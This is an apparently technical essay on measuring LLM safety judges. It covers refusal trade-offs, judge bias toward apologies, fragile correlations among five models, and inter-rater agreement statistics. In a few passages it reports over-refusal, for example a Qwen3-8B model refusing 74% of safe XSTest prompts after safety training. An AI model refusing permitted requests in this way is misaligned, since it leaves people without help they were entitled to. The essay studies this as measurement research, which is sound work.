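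The wording of a refusal also affects how users react. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a user study of how chatbots decline requests, users reacted most negatively to direct refusals and least negatively to partial answers. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found that users were more satisfied with hallucinated (made-up) answers than with refusals. When refusals were rare, adding an explanation raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91.

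The refusals may still have been correct, since someone who asks for help with a crime will probably give even a correct refusal a bad rating. But if a study combines user ratings with safety scores, and the models differ mainly in how often they refuse, the safer models will tend to look worse.

Some, but not all, models with better safety records refuse more harmless requests. The trade-off is easy to see when developers train a single model to be more cautious. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation. Its average rate of unsafe answers on three broader safety benchmarks fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. But on XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that look dangerous, its refusal rate rose from 2% to 74%.

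Better training data can reduce over-refusal. In a separate comparison, López-Ávila and colleagues replaced borrowed examples of helpful answers with checked answers from the model itself. Over-refusal fell from 15.2% to 5.2%, but harmful answers increased modestly.

The pattern can disappear across different models. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found a correlation of −0.032 between over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests in 21 models. One of them, Airavata, refused 40.7% of harmless requests but still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones. The robot study found no significant correlation across all 72 of its models, although the correlation was strongly negative among the Claude models and among seven Gemini models (−0.821).

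A likely reason is that models from different developers vary in how well they can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. This ability can raise or lower a model's scores on both measures together, which hides the trade-off. Models in the same family may have more similar abilities and differ mainly in how cautious they are. But SSP-Bench found a strong trade-off in its overall sample, so an evaluator can't assume either result for a new set of models.

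### When the measurement creates the trade-off

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological misuse. Their defense score, from 0 to 100, measures how well a model holds out over five rounds of increasingly insistent requests, and a high score means safe. They used a different set of questions to calculate expected harm:

expected harm = (1 − share of questions not answered) × average severity of the answers given

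The correlation between defense and expected harm was −0.855. Both measure safety, but higher scores are better for defense and worse for expected harm, so the minus sign means that the two measures agree. Jin and colleagues warn that some of this agreement exists "by construction", because an empty reply gets nearly full marks for defense and counts as zero harm.

Three versions of Claude Opus returned empty replies in 68% to 79% of the turns in the defense test, probably because a filter removed the reply before it reached the user. On the harm questions, Claude Opus 4.5 gave a written refusal 3.5% of the time and an empty reply another 19.5% of the time. Its expected harm was 58.3, the lowest of the 12 models, but the figure rises to 73.0 if we assume that the missing replies were as severe as the visible ones.

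Among the answers that models did give, the correlation between defense and severity was +0.326, with a 95% interval from −0.283 to 0.782. The data therefore don't show that models with better defenses write milder answers once they comply.

FUSE has no human ratings of quality, but empty replies could easily distort a study that has them. People would give an empty reply the lowest rating, while a harm judge might score it as perfectly safe. A model that returned empty replies because of an unreliable connection could then appear to trade quality for safety.

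A judge can also mistake the style of a safe answer for safety. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 judges by adding an apology to the start of an answer. In one example, a model says that it is sorry but can't respond, then supplies the requested tweets claiming that chemtrails are real. The judge had to say which version was safer, the original or the apologetic one, or call it a tie. A tie is correct because the harmful content is identical.

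Net preference for the apologetic version is the share of pairs in which a model chose the apology minus the share in which it chose the original. It was 97% for GPT-4 Turbo and 83% for GPT-4o. Command R+ was almost unaffected, and the smaller Command R had a net preference of 49% for the version without the apology.

The effect was much smaller in a more realistic test, where the judges compared answers from two different models and only one model's answers included the apology. The largest change in a model's win rate was 15 points, which is still enough to change a close ranking. Checking the judges against people wouldn't reliably have caught the problem, because judges that agreed more often with human raters weren't necessarily more resistant to apologies. All 11 judges are older models, so current ones need to be tested separately.

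If users find apologetic answers tiresome and an LLM judge scores them as safer, the judge's safety scores will correlate negatively with user ratings even if all the answers are equally harmful.

The choice of models can have a similar effect. Imagine nine models, one for each combination of a quality score of 1, 2 or 3 and a safety score of 1, 2 or 3, where a high safety score means safe. Quality and safety are unrelated, so r = 0. Now suppose that a research team considers only models whose two scores add up to at least 4. This removes three models and leaves six:

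| Model | Quality | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 3 |
| D | 3 | 1 |
| E | 3 | 2 |
| F | 3 | 3 |

Both means are now 7/3. The products of the differences from the means sum to −5/3, and the squared differences sum to 10/3 for each score, so:

r = (−5/3) / √(10/3 × 10/3) = −0.5

The correlation appeared without any change to the models, because a model that was poor in either quality or safety could stay in only if it was very good in the other. If the team kept only the models with a total of exactly 4, r would be −1.

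Selection like this is common. Developers may not release a model that is both weak and unsafe, and researchers often start from a leaderboard that combines several qualities. Han and colleagues recommend having a judge eliminate the weakest models before people rate the rest, which would select models in the same way if the judge's composite score included safety. The remaining models would be a poor sample for studying whether improving safety reduces quality.

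### When better answers get higher harm scores

On some scales, the harm score increases with the quality of the answer by definition. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for testing harm judges, defines a response as harmful only if it is unsafe, relevant to the request and useful to the person who made it. The paper also reviews existing judge prompts, one of which bases a rating from 1 to 10 partly on the response's clarity, accuracy and level of detail. Refusals and irrelevant answers get a 1.

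This makes sense for research on misuse, where a vague or incoherent answer to a dangerous question does little damage. But people also look for clarity, accuracy and detail in a good answer. Among answers to harmful requests, such a score should therefore correlate positively with human ratings of quality. If someone reverses it and calls it a safety score, the correlation becomes negative, and safety seems to decline as models become more capable.

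The severity score in FUSE is of this kind. It gives points for how complete an answer is and how easily someone could carry it out. Models with more scientific knowledge tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.469, but the interval, −0.217 to 0.852, includes zero.

Bedrock's Harmfulness metric, by contrast, is yes-or-no, so a clumsy insult counts as much as a well-written one. Results from the two kinds of scale aren't interchangeable, even though both are called harmfulness scores.

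Judges don't always follow the stricter definition either. *HarmMetric Eval* found that they tended to overrate the harm of replies that agree to help but provide nothing useful, even when prompted to treat such replies as harmless.

### How to tell the cases apart

An evaluator who finds a negative correlation between a safety score and human ratings can work through these checks:

1. Write down what a high number means on each scale, and reverse any scale whose definition requires it. If the human ratings and the reversed score now rise together, there is no trade-off to explain.
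2. Check what the people rated. If they never rated harm, the correlation can't show whether the judge recognises it.
3. Recalculate without refusals, empty replies and unfinished sentences, and report how many there were for each model. A trade-off that disappears at this point came from missing answers, which may still matter to users.
4. Add an apology to some outputs, remove it from others, and run the judge again. A sound safety score should barely change.
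5. Find out how the models got into the comparison. If someone selected them on a total that included safety, add the rejected models back before drawing conclusions about a trade-off.
6. Read the harm rubric for words like "detailed", "complete" and "useful". If they are there, some of the correlation with quality is a matter of definition.

In the interview study, the score's direction mostly explains the negative correlation, since reversing the score makes the correlation +0.87. Refusals, empty replies, a judge's liking for apologies and selection on a total can't explain the original minus sign, because they would all tend to make the correlation between Stereotyping and quality positive. Invented stereotypes, unfinished sentences or a judge's general dislike of weak answers could explain it, but it could also be due to where eight flags happened to fall.

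## Correlation when scores barely vary

Eight flags can produce a correlation of −0.87 because correlations don't depend on the absolute size of the differences between scores. Pearson's formula divides by the spread of both sets of scores, so r stays the same if every gap in one set shrinks to a thousandth of its size. Spearman's ρ depends only on the order of the scores.

Switching to Pearson hardly helps. The published averages give r = −0.77 between Stereotyping and the human composite.

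### Changing a few flags

Suppose GPT-5.1 had three Stereotyping flags instead of none. The rank columns show each model's distance from the mean rank of 3, and the last column multiplies the composite rank by the new Stereotyping rank.

| Model | Composite rank | Stereotyping rank, actual flags | Stereotyping rank, 3 flags for GPT-5.1 | New product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ | −2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
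| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2 | −2 | 1 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Qwen 3-32B | 1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

The products now sum to −1.5 instead of −8.5. The bottom of the fraction stays the same, so the correlation drops from −0.87 to:

ρ = −1.5 / √(10 × 9.5) = −0.15

Three flags are 0.4% of GPT-5.1's 712 outputs. With five, the correlation would be positive:

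| Flags for GPT-5.1 | ρ with the composite |
|---|---|
| 0 (actual) | −0.87 |
| 1 | −0.78 |
| 2 | −0.37 |
| 3 | −0.15 |
| 4 | 0.00 |
| 5 | +0.15 |

Adding or removing any one flag leaves ρ between −0.67 and −0.87. But chance could easily change one model's count by three flags. If all five models had the same true flag rate and the judge again raised eight flags, GPT-5.1 would get none 17% of the time and three or more 20% of the time.

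### Exact p-values

A p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, if the two sets of scores were unrelated. Han and colleagues report p = .05 for the −0.87 and p = .04 for the two correlations of 0.90. These figures match a common approximation that converts ρ into a t statistic:

t = ρ × √[(n − 2) / (1 − ρ²)]

For ρ = −0.87 and n = 5, t is −3.09 and p is .054. SciPy's *spearmanr* function calculates this kind of p-value, and its documentation warns that the p-value is accurate only for samples of more than 500 observations. In the documentation's example with six pairs of numbers, the approximate p-value is .072 and the exact one is .103.

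A permutation test gives the exact p-value. If two sets of scores are unrelated, every way of pairing them is equally likely, as SciPy's *Spearman correlation coefficient* explains. With five models there are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 pairings, few enough to check them all. Four of them give a correlation between Stereotyping and the composite of −0.87 or lower, and another four give +0.87 or higher, so the p-value is 8/120, or .067.

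| Judge metric | Human criterion | ρ | Published p | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping | Composite | −0.87 | .05 | .067 |
| Faithfulness | Interpretive coherence | 0.90 | .04 | .083 |
| Correctness | Interpretive coherence | 0.90 | .04 | .083 |
| Coherence | Composite | 0.67 | .22 | .27 |

The 0.90 correlation is stronger than the −0.87 but has a higher exact p-value. Neither ranking behind the 0.90 contains a tie. Of the 120 possible pairings of those rankings, one matches perfectly, four swap a single pair of neighbours, which gives 0.90, and five mirror these at the negative end. Ten pairings therefore give a correlation at least as strong as 0.90 in either direction. The tie between Llama and Qwen on Stereotyping changes which correlations are possible, and slightly fewer pairings reach 0.87 in either direction.

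With five models and no ties, a rank correlation can have a two-sided p-value below .05 only if the two rankings match perfectly or are exactly reversed, which gives a p-value of 2/120, or about .017. None of the correlations in Han and colleagues' table has a p-value below .05.

### Twenty correlations, twelve comparisons

The table has 20 correlations, and a researcher who runs many tests should expect some strong results by chance. If 20 independent tests each had a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive would be 64%.

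These tests aren't independent, however. Faithfulness and Correctness rank the five models identically, and the rankings by nuance and the composite also match each other. This leaves four distinct judge rankings and three distinct human rankings, or 12 comparisons. The two correlations of 0.90 are a single result that appears twice, and so are the two correlations of −0.87.

We can calculate how many strong correlations chance would produce by going through all 120 pairings for each of the 12 comparisons. On average, 1.03 of the 12 would reach 0.87 in either direction. The study found two, so its most striking figures are close to what we would expect from unrelated rankings.

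The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the .05 threshold by the number of tests. With 12 comparisons, the threshold becomes .004. No correlation among five models can meet it, because even a perfect one has a p-value of .017. A correlation among seven models could, since a perfect one has a p-value of 2/5,040, or .0004.

### Do the models differ in how often they get flagged?

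The permutation test takes the ranks as given, so it treats GPT-5.1 as certainly better than Qwen on Stereotyping, although they differ by one flag. A separate test can check whether the flags show any difference between the models.

If all five models had the same true rate, each would be expected to get 8/5 = 1.6 flags. The chi-square statistic measures how far the actual counts (O) are from the expected ones (E):

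χ² = Σ(O − E)² / E = (0.16 + 5.76 + 2.56 + 0.36 + 0.36) / 1.6 = 5.75

Five models give four degrees of freedom, for which the standard table gives p = .22. An exact test is better here because the table is unreliable when expected counts are below about 5. Eight flags can fall on five models in 5⁸ = 390,625 ways. In 117,625 of these, the counts are at least as uneven as 0, 1, 1, 2 and 4, so the exact p-value is .30. The exact p-value for the four Harmfulness flags is .81.

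Five models with identical flag rates would produce flags as unevenly spread as these nearly a third of the time. The correlation therefore relies on a ranking of models whose true rates may not differ.

The test doesn't prove that the rates are equal. Gemini's four flags are compatible with a true rate between about 0.15% and 1.4%, and GPT-5.1's zero flags with a rate of up to about 0.5%. If the judge had raised 16 flags in the same proportions, χ² would be 11.5 (p ≈ .02), which would be fair evidence of a difference. The test also assumes that flags are independent, which may not be true because all five models interpreted the same excerpts, and one remark by a teacher could have led to several flags.

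### The same standard for Coherence

Han and colleagues preferred Coherence to the safety metrics, but the exact p-value for Coherence's correlation with the composite (0.67) is four times the p-value for Stereotyping's (−0.87).

The correlation of 0.67 is just as fragile. It would have been 0.10 if the judge had given just one of GPT-5.1's 712 sentences a 1 for Coherence instead of a 5.

Gemini's 84 steps below the top rating must come from at least 21 outputs, while the six steps lost by all the other models combined could come from as few as two. The judge almost certainly found Gemini's sentences less coherent than the other models', perhaps because so many of Gemini's stop partway through.

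To see how much of the correlation rests on this, we can keep the difference between Gemini and the rest and treat the other four models as tied:

| Human criterion | ρ with Coherence, as published | ρ with the other four tied | Exact p, other four tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite | 0.67 | 0.35 | .80 |
| Interpretive coherence | 0.36 | 0.71 | .40 |

The correlation with the composite falls by almost half, and the correlation with interpretive coherence doubles. The weak published agreement between the two kinds of coherence therefore comes entirely from the order of four models whose scores on the metric barely differ. Neither new figure is good evidence of agreement, though, because a metric that separates only one model from the other four provides little information about how all five rank.

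The correlations do not justify keeping Coherence and dismissing Stereotyping, since both rest on tiny score differences and the Stereotyping correlation is stronger. A better reason to treat them differently is that the Coherence scores contain one well-supported finding, about Gemini, and the Stereotyping scores contain none. A team could use Coherence to question Gemini's outputs, but not to choose among the other four models.

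The correlations for Faithfulness and Correctness have a different weakness, which is that they are based on too few models. The scores themselves vary enough that small changes in the judge's verdicts wouldn't reorder most of the models.

### One flagged output among 60

Correlating single outputs instead of model averages gives more data points, but a rare flag causes trouble there too. When one variable is yes-or-no, the Pearson correlation simplifies to:

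r = d × √[p × (1 − p)]

Here p is the share of flagged outputs. The gap d is the average rating of the flagged outputs minus that of the unflagged ones, in standard deviations of all the ratings.

Suppose a judge flags one output in 60, and raters put it two standard deviations below the rest:

r = −2 × √(1/60 × 59/60) = −0.26

With 60 outputs, a correlation beyond ±0.254 has a p-value below .05, so this one is barely statistically significant. A paper could report a significant negative correlation between harmfulness and quality that depends entirely on one sentence. r would be about 0 if raters had given that sentence an average rating, and +0.26 if they had rated it two standard deviations above the rest. Without it, the harm scores would be constant and r would be undefined.

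The p-value correctly reflects that a rating two standard deviations from the average is unusual. But that rating belongs to a single output, and a low rating can have many causes besides harm. Before reporting a correlation like this, a researcher should recalculate it with each flagged output removed in turn.

The formula also shows how much averaging by model can inflate a correlation. In the interview study, 0.22% of the 3,560 outputs were flagged for Stereotyping. Even if raters had scored every flagged output two standard deviations below the others, the correlation across single outputs would have been only −0.09.

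### Why a narrow range shrinks a correlation but doesn't reverse it

Suppose a judge's harm scores correlate at 0.6 with human ratings of harm on a varied set of texts, from recipes to death threats. If an evaluator runs the same judge on interviews about mathematics, which differ much less in harm, the correlation will be lower. This effect is called range restriction.

Psychologists know the problem from admission tests, because they can compare test scores with later grades only for the students who got in. For selection on the test itself, the standard formula goes back to Karl Pearson and Robert Thorndike. Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, use it to estimate the full-range correlation from the restricted one. Turned around, it predicts the restricted correlation r from the full-range correlation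 ρ:

r = uρ / √(1 − ρ² + u²ρ²)

Here u is the standard deviation of the scores in the narrow sample divided by that in the full range. If the spread on the interviews is a fifth of the spread on the varied texts, u is 0.2:

r = (0.2 × 0.6) / √(1 − 0.36 + 0.04 × 0.36) = 0.12 / 0.81 = 0.15

The formula assumes that the relationship is a straight line and that ratings scatter equally around that line at every score. The slope then stays the same in the narrow sample, but the line accounts for less of the variation in ratings because the scores cover less of the line. Because u and the square root in the formula are both positive, r always has the same sign as ρ.

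*Correction for Range Restriction* (Carretta and Ree, 2021) describes a study of 147,288 US Navy enlistment test scores that applied stricter and stricter cut-offs, from accepting everyone to accepting the top tenth. The correlation between test scores and later performance fell steadily as the cut-off rose.

If a true positive correlation turns negative in a narrow sample, something other than the narrow range must be responsible. Noise is the most commonly suspected cause. If the correlation within the restricted range is 0.15 and the data are roughly normal, a sample of 60 outputs would give a negative correlation about 13% of the time, and a sample of five would do so about 39% of the time.

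Selection on another variable can also reverse the sign of a correlation. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Forces let 1,036 men into pilot training regardless of their aptitude scores. Carretta and Ree report that in the full group, all the aptitude tests correlated positively with success. But among the men who would have met the standards in force at the end of the war, one test correlated negatively, which they attribute to the selection.

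Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017), in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, simulated 1,000 applicants with two scores each. The correlation between the scores was 0.01 among all applicants but −0.71 among the 20% with the highest totals. This is the same effect as among the imaginary models chosen on their total of quality and safety.

Correcting a saturated score's correlation for range restriction also magnifies noise. Suppose the true restricted correlation is 0.15, but a study finds −0.05 by chance. With u = 0.2, the correction turns −0.05 into −0.24, although the true full-range correlation is +0.6. Skewed scores distort the correction further, according to *Skew and kurtosis distort range restriction adjustments*, and a flag on 0.2% of outputs is extremely skewed. A safer way to assess the judge is to collect material with a wider range of harm.

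### What machine translation researchers found

Machine translation researchers ran into these problems years before LLM judges became common. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) holds an annual competition in which automatic metrics score translations, and the organisers compare those scores with human ratings. Early rounds used Spearman's ρ. Many translation systems were almost equally good, and ρ heavily penalised a metric for putting two such systems in the wrong order. WMT switched to Pearson's r in 2014.

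In 2019, the leading metrics often had correlations of around 0.9 with human ratings across all systems. When the organisers kept only the best systems, the correlation fell in 7 of 18 language pairs, and with four systems left it was near zero or negative. The metrics seemed to stop working on good translations.

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, tested this explanation. They calculated the correlation for the four worst systems, then shifted the group up one place at a time until it contained the four best. The correlation was unstable at every level of quality. For German to English, BLEU, a metric that counts matching word sequences, had a correlation of about 1 for the systems ranked 2 to 5 and about −1 for those ranked 1 to 4, although the two groups differ by only one system.

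They found no consistent link between the systems' quality and the correlation. They argue that much of the instability may be noise rather than a flaw in the metrics, because there were so few systems and their quality was so similar. The interview study had one more model than their smallest groups.

A single unusual system could also create a strong correlation where there was none. The table shows YiSi-2, a metric that compares a translation directly with the source text:

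| Translation direction | Systems | r, all systems | r, without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 22 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| English to Russian | 12 | −0.77 | 0.13 |
| Gujarati to English | 11 | −0.57 | 0.82 |

For English to Russian, YiSi-2 gave a very high score to one poor system. That error alone produced a correlation of −0.77, and its scores for the other 11 systems were almost unrelated to the human ratings.

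Mathur and colleagues recommend calculating correlations with and without outliers. They divide each system's distance from the median human score by 1.483 times the median of all such distances, and count the system as an outlier if the result is above 2.5. They use only human scores because removing systems with strange metric scores would hide the metric's mistakes. None of the five models in the interview study is an outlier, and the largest value is 1.03, for Command R+. Removing outliers therefore can't fix a correlation that comes from tiny gaps in the judge's scores.

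Translation researchers also had to decide how to handle ties, which became more common as systems improved and more translations had no errors. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, found that human raters gave both translations the same score in up to 53% of pairs. GEMBA-GPT-4, an LLM judge that prompts GPT-4 for a quality score, tied 70% of English-to-German pairs, while Metric-X, a metric trained to predict human scores, tied 0.7%.

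The usual statistic for single translations was Kendall's τ (tau), which counts the pairs that a metric and the raters put in the same order and subtracts those they put in opposite orders. Its variants treat ties differently, and among 18 metrics, GEMBA-GPT-4 ranked first on one variant and fifteenth on another.

Most variants give a metric no credit for scoring two translations equally when raters do. In one example, raters score six translations 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, which is wrong about one of the 15 pairs. Another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which is wrong about six pairs, because it gives different scores to the four translations that raters scored equally. The variant that WMT used in 2022 gives the two metrics almost the same correlation, 0.78 and 0.77.

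Constant scores also caused a problem because WMT calculated a correlation for each source sentence, then averaged them without the undefined ones. A metric could therefore raise its average by giving tied scores on difficult sentences. Deutsch and colleagues showed this by rounding Metric-X's scores into a few broad bands, which raised its correlation substantially.

MaTESe, a metric that tends to give tied scores, appeared to beat Metric-X, with an average correlation of 0.281 compared with 0.270. But MaTESe's average covered only 773 sentences, while Metric-X's covered 1,133. On the same 773 sentences, Metric-X's was 0.296. Anyone who averages correlations across prompts should therefore report how many prompts dropped out.

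Deutsch and colleagues propose pairwise accuracy instead, the share of pairs that a metric either puts in the right order or correctly calls a tie. In the example above, the two metrics score 0.93 and 0.60. The measure is always defined, but its values need a baseline for comparison. On the English-to-German data, a metric that gave every translation the same score would get 0.534, and the best real metric got 0.605.

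Metrics with finely graded scores almost never produce exact ties, so Deutsch and colleagues also choose a threshold and count any smaller difference as a tie. We can do something similar for the interview study by treating two models as tied unless the judge's scores differ significantly. On Stereotyping, the largest gap is between Gemini, with four flags, and GPT-5.1, with none. That gap isn't significant (exact p = .125), so all ten pairs of models are ties. On Coherence, Gemini scores significantly lower than each of the other four models, and the remaining six pairs are ties. The average human ratings also place Gemini below three of those four models, but they place Command R+ slightly below Gemini.

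## Agreement when almost every item gets the same label

The judge's Harmfulness and Stereotyping verdicts are yes-or-no labels. A more direct check than correlating them with quality ratings is to have a person label the same outputs and count how often the two agree. The interview study has no such labels, but its numbers make a good example. The judge flagged four of Gemini's 712 interpretations for stereotyping. Suppose a person had read the same 712 sentences and also flagged four. Here are two possible results:

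| | Both flag | Only the judge flags | Only the person flags | Neither flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared flags | 0 | 4 | 4 | 704 |
| Two shared flags | 2 | 2 | 2 | 706 |

Raw agreement is 704/712, or 98.9%, when the judge flags none of the four sentences the person flagged. It rises only to 708/712, or 99.4%, when the judge flags half of them.

### Three ways to correct for chance

Two raters who nearly always answer "no" will agree often, whatever the items are. In an example from UCSF's *Reliability and measurement error*, two radiologists each call 5 of 200 films abnormal and agree on 95% of the films, even though they never call the same film abnormal. Cohen's kappa, Krippendorff's alpha and Gwet's AC1 are all designed to correct for chance agreement, but each is based on a different definition of chance.

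Cohen's kappa (κ) and AC1 share a general formula:

coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For kappa, chance agreement is what the raters would reach if each kept their own rate of yes answers but handed them out at random. If those rates are p₁ and p₂:

chance agreement for κ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Both rates in the example are 4/712, or 0.0056, so chance agreement is 0.98883. With no shared flags:

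κ = (0.98876 − 0.98883) / (1 − 0.98883) = −0.006

With two shared flags, observed agreement rises to 0.99438 and κ is 0.50.

Krippendorff's alpha (α) starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Expected disagreement is the chance that two labels differ if we draw them at random from a pool of both raters' labels. If Y of the N pooled labels are "yes":

expected disagreement = 2Y(N − Y) / [N(N − 1)]

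Here Y is 8 and N is 1,424, which gives an expected disagreement of 0.0112. Alpha is −0.005 if the two raters flag no items in common and 0.50 if they flag two in common. Alpha also works with more than two raters, missing labels and numerical scales.

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, starts from the idea that raters are certain about most items and guess on the rest, and that a guess is like a coin toss. Coin tosses would spread the labels evenly, so very uneven labels suggest that there was little guessing. If q is the average of p₁ and p₂, Gwet estimates the share of items with a guess as 4q(1 − q). Half of these will match by luck:

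chance agreement for AC1 = 2q(1 − q)

In the example, chance agreement is 0.011 for AC1 and 0.989 for kappa. AC1 is 0.989 with no shared flags and 0.994 with two.

Positive agreement is simpler and leaves out the items that neither rater flagged:

positive agreement = 2 × shared flags / (one rater's flags + the other's flags)

The table adds three more cases:

| | Raw agreement | κ | α | AC1 | Positive agreement |
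|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared flags | 98.9% | −0.006 | −0.005 | 0.989 | 0 |
| One shared flag | 99.2% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.991 | 0.25 |
| Two shared flags | 99.4% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.994 | 0.50 |
| Person flags four, judge flags none | 99.4% | 0 | −0.002 | 0.994 | 0 |
| Neither flags anything | 100% | undefined | undefined | 1 | undefined |

Kappa and positive agreement are nearly identical here for a simple reason. If both raters flag at the same rate p, then:

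κ = (positive agreement − p) / (1 − p)

When p is tiny, it hardly changes the result. Kappa then mostly measures whether the raters flag the same items, while AC1 mostly measures how many items they label the same way. A judge that never flags anything gets the same AC1, 0.994, as a judge that finds half of the items the person flagged.

Kappa depends on the flags, and there are so few of them that each shared flag moves it by 0.25. If the judge flagged two of the four outputs the person flagged, the 95% interval for the share it would find in the long run would be 7% to 93%. We could still be confident that the overlap wasn't luck, because two raters who each flag four of 712 outputs at random will share two or more only about once in 7,000 tries.

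### The kappa paradox

In 1990, Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described two paradoxes of kappa. The better-known one is that kappa can be very low even though the raters agree on almost everything, as in the case with no shared flags. When chance agreement is 0.989, perfect agreement is only 0.011 higher, so a handful of disagreements is enough to reduce kappa to zero. The other is that, for the same raw agreement, kappa can be higher when the raters differ in how often they use each label. That effect is negligible when flags are as rare as these.

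If both raters give every item the same label, kappa is 0/0, and papers handle this differently. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which compares two models' labels for research papers, calls it undefined and reports raw agreement and AC1. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), in which pairs of clinicians diagnosed personality disorders, gives a kappa of 1.000 where neither clinician diagnosed anyone. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) gives 0.00 for an attribute on which the raters agreed about all 14 models. Readers could easily mistake that 0.00 for poor agreement, since kappa under perfect agreement is either 1 or undefined.

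### The case for AC1 or raw agreement

Kappa can change a great deal even when the raters' accuracy stays the same. Gwet shows this for raters who are equally accurate on harmful and harmless items. Suppose two raters each label 95% of both kinds correctly and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on 90.5% of items however common harm is. If half the items are harmful, kappa and AC1 are both 0.81, but if 1% are, kappa is 0.14 and AC1 is 0.89. Someone who compared the two kappas might wrongly conclude that the raters had become careless.

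*Clinicians are right not to like Cohen’s κ* has a smaller example, in which two rheumatologists agree on 38 of 46 cases. Kappa is 0.63 if they find disease progression in about 37% of the cases, and lower if they find it in 80%.

Young and Moody (2026) found the same thing with LLM judges in *Code as a Weapon*. They collected 6,675 malicious requests from eight existing sets, and five judges decided whether each request asked for working code or for knowledge. In four of the sets, more than 99% of the majority labels were "code". The table omits the eighth set, which has only ten prompts. The kappa is Fleiss' kappa, which allows more than two raters and uses their pooled label rates.

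| Set of prompts | Prompts | Average agreement between judges | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalwareBench | 320 | 0.989 | −0.006 |
| RMCBench | 473 | 0.975 | −0.012 |
| ASTRA | 1,995 | 0.925 | −0.020 |
| RedCode | 160 | 0.850 | −0.081 |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.963 | 0.910 |
| Scam2Prompt | 1,377 | 0.901 | 0.768 |
| CySecBench | 1,820 | 0.839 | 0.664 |

The judges agreed more often on MalwareBench than on any other set, yet its kappa is negative. On the three sets with a mixture of labels, the same judges with the same instructions reached kappas of 0.66 to 0.91. This is good evidence that they could tell code from knowledge, despite the negative kappas. Young and Moody therefore use raw agreement to summarize the four lopsided sets.

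*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) provides the most extreme example. Six judges answered yes-or-no questions about a model's responses, such as whether a response was a refusal. To test consistency, each judge saw the responses in English and in five translations. For 300 responses to questions on topics such as finance and hiring, the refusal verdicts of one judge, Command-A, matched 99.89% of the time across languages, but alpha was 0.00. A single differing verdict out of 1,800 would produce both figures. On violent and criminal requests, which the model often refused, the same judge's raw agreement was lower, at 95.97%, but its alpha was 0.91.

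The problem also affects rating scales. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators gave identical scores for the form of legal summaries 78.6% of the time and were never more than a point apart, but kappa was −0.11.

AC1 estimates also often varied less from sample to sample than several kappas when labels were skewed and samples were small, according to simulations cited in *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026). Some researchers who work with LLM judges have accepted such arguments. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out of its validation table because the samples are deliberately skewed, and *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) uses AC1 as its main measure of agreement between people and models.

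### The case against replacing kappa with AC1

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, argue that the two coefficients measure different things. Kappa compares observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance. AC1 instead subtracts 2q(1 − q), the *disagreement* expected between two unrelated raters who both say "yes" at the average rate q. This term is close to zero when nearly all the labels are the same, so AC1 barely corrects the observed agreement.

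As a result, AC1 can be high when the raters' verdicts have nothing to do with each other. If both say "yes" at rate p, independently, and d = 2p(1 − p), their AC1 will be:

AC1 with no association = (1 − 2d) / (1 − d)

This is 0 when p is 0.5, 0.78 when p is 0.1 or 0.9, and 0.989 when p is 4/712. Two people who each flagged four of the 712 sentences without reading them would almost certainly get an AC1 of about 0.989 and a kappa of about zero.

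Vach and Gerke also warn against reading AC1 on the verbal scale that Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed for kappa in 1977, where 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" agreement and anything above 0.80 is "almost perfect". On that scale, the two people who didn't read the sentences would be in "almost perfect" agreement. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* gives the same warning. Even for kappa the bands are a convention, and *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged they were arbitrary.

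AC1 can be high even when raters hardly ever agree on which items should get the rare label, and one of the strongest recommendations of AC1 contains an example. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials and concluded that AC1 might always be appropriate. For whether a trial had randomised individuals or communities, AC1 was 0.881 and kappa was 0.042. All three evaluators gave the same answer for 48 trials. But the published totals show that they used the label "community" only ten times, one evaluator never used it, and only one trial got it from two people. Kappa is low because the evaluators hardly ever agreed on which trials had randomised communities.

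For the type of trial design, AC1 was 0.781 and kappa was 0.230. Zec and colleagues say that the evaluators lacked the expertise to tell the less common designs from the usual one, so the low kappa reflected a real weakness that AC1 alone would not have shown.

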